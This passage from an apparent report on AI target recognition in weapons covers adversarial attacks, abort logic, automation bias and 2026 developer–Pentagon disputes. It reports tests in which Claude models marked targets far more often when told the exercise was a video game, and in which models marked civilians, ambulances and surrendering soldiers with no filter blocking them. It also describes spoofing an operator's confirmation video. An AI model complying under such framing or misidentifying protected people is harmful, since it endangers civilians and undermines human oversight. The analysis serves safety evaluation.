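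*Anomaly detectors* look for pictures that differ from ordinary ones. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten published detectors and defeated all of them with attacks designed to fool both the detector and the network. False alarms are a separate problem. A detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of pictures will raise a false alarm about every three seconds on a camera that takes 30 pictures a second. Designers can require several alarms in a row before the drone reacts, but in the last seconds of a dive it has little time to wait. Public error rates for such detectors on real weapons are hard to find, so a maker who relies on a detector should have to measure both missed attacks and false alarms on the weapon itself.

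The drone could also break off its attack whenever the classification is uncertain. The network's score is a poor measure of uncertainty, because an attack can raise a bus's "tank" score to 0.97. Disagreement between separately trained networks is a better warning sign, although an attack that transfers from one to another can make them give the same wrong label. The drone must also be able to break off safely. If it has already started its dive, it needs a height above which it can still pull out, and a rule for disarming the warhead if it comes down somewhere else.

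An enemy can also exploit caution. If any strange pattern makes the drone break off, painting strange patterns on tanks will protect them. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) points out that military systems often have to continue in a degraded state because inaction can itself be a mission failure. The harm from holding fire depends on the weapon. A strike drone that holds fire lets the tank survive for now, which is usually better than hitting a bus, but an air-defence battery that holds fire lets the missile through, as happened at Dhahran.

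Language models can also refuse requests, but they usually do so based on a learned judgement about the request. In Vals's tests with computer-generated battlefield scenes, Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked targets in 36 percent of responses to a plain request and in 82 percent when the researchers said the exercise was a video game. Refusal also changed between versions. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6 percent of responses about satellite pictures, compared with 92 percent for Opus 5.5. Developers who need dependable refusals should put them in program logic outside the model, where a claim about a video game has no effect.

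### Can a person catch the mistake?

Amoroso and colleagues argue that a human should serve as a "fail-safe" because people and networks make different mistakes. The argument is good for adversarial patterns, such as the faint changes that made a network classify a school bus as an ostrich. It is much weaker for decoys, since a convincing wooden rocket launcher can fool both a person and a network.

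An operator who could spot a mistake may still miss it. If the recogniser proposes a wrong target in 2 percent of cases, an operator who catches 90 percent of those errors reduces the rate to 0.2 percent. If habit or hurry lowers the catch rate to 40 percent, the error rate is 1.2 percent, and more than half of the operator's protection is lost.

People come to rely on machines that are usually right, a tendency psychologists call *automation bias*. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. People with a highly reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than people without one. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when it contradicted other instruments that they knew to be fully reliable.

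Time pressure makes independent judgement harder. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both of its crew. The British inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as an incoming missile and that the operators had about a minute to decide. US Central Command reported striking 1,000 targets in a day in Iran. At that pace, one person checking every target without a break would have 86 seconds for each, and ten people always on duty would have about 14 minutes. Whether 14 minutes is enough depends on how much the reviewer can look up independently.

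The operator's video may also pass through the compromised part. On the HACMS quadcopter, the unverified camera program drew boxes around objects and sent the video to the ground. When the red team took over its partition, the flight controls stayed safe, but a subtler attacker might have left the program running and altered the video. In the same way, an operator asked to confirm a target on the strike drone could approve a picture that the attacker had faked. One remedy is for a small verified program to sign each picture as it leaves the camera, before the recogniser can change it. The operator would then see the signed picture without boxes or labels. The signature would expose later changes, but it would not protect against a decoy placed in front of the lens.

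Software can mislead people long before a weapon is launched. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* reports that in spring 2026 an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly stated that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons, and US forces nearly boarded it. An analyst had apparently used a chatbot to write the report. Officers further along the chain would have reviewed a written claim without a picture of the cargo to check it against.

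Errors would still occur without the machine, because people also misidentify targets. The same article cites an analysis that attributed to misidentification about half of the civilian casualties it examined that US forces had caused in Afghanistan. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, used that finding to argue that AI could eventually save civilians by identifying targets better than people do. A fair test would compare a person alone, the machine alone and the two together on the same scenes, including manipulated ones, with the time limits and displays of a real mission.

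Jamming limits this safeguard further. If the link is likely to fail, the operator can approve only a place or a type of target before launch, without seeing what the camera will see. Sofia and colleagues argue that operators must be able to intervene or abort in time to affect the outcome, and that a system cut off from them must be able to abort its own mission. On the strike drone, a monitor could enforce the second requirement by disarming the warhead if the link stays down longer than a set time. That would also remove much of the military reason for putting a recogniser on the drone.

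Investigators could at least check afterwards whether a person took part. Amoroso and colleagues favour a "glass box" that securely records each engagement for an international inspector. The record could show that an operator saw a picture for four seconds and pressed "approve". Inspectors would have to judge whether the operator had made a decision or only followed the machine.

### What AI developers and the Pentagon said in 2026

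The reliability of AI for weapons became a public dispute in February 2026. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that select and engage targets with no human involved. He supported partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine and said that fully autonomous ones might prove critical later. He also offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but wrote that it had not accepted. In a follow-up statement, Anthropic said that using current models in fully autonomous weapons would endanger American troops and civilians.

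According to Amodei, the Pentagon would contract only with AI companies that allowed "any lawful use" of their models, and it threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards* cites an Axios report that officials had begun that process by asking Boeing and Lockheed Martin how much they relied on Claude. The demand concerns who may set limits on a model's use, so it does not address the claim that the models are unreliable. KJZZ reports that a Pentagon memo in January had called for an "AI-first" fighting force.

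The Pentagon accepted wording about testing in its contract with OpenAI. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) quotes a clause that cites Directive 3000.09 and requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment. Another clause says that OpenAI's models will not independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That condition matters because the directive lets senior officials approve weapons that choose their own targets.

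OpenAI relies on containment as well as on the contract. It runs its models only in the cloud, with its own safety software and staff involved, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. Cloud-only deployment does prevent a drone that has lost its link from using the models. But a drone with a working link could in principle get its target from a remote model, and preventing that depends on OpenAI's filters, its staff and the contract.

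In simulated tests that Vals published in November, models from several companies marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as targets, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. Anthropic's models did worst, and the researchers reported that no automated filter blocked any response. The results support Amodei's view of reliability. An Anthropic spokesperson said that such uses break the company's rules, that the tests measured image recognition and not performance in a real operation, and that more safeguards were coming. OpenAI also said it was developing more safeguards.
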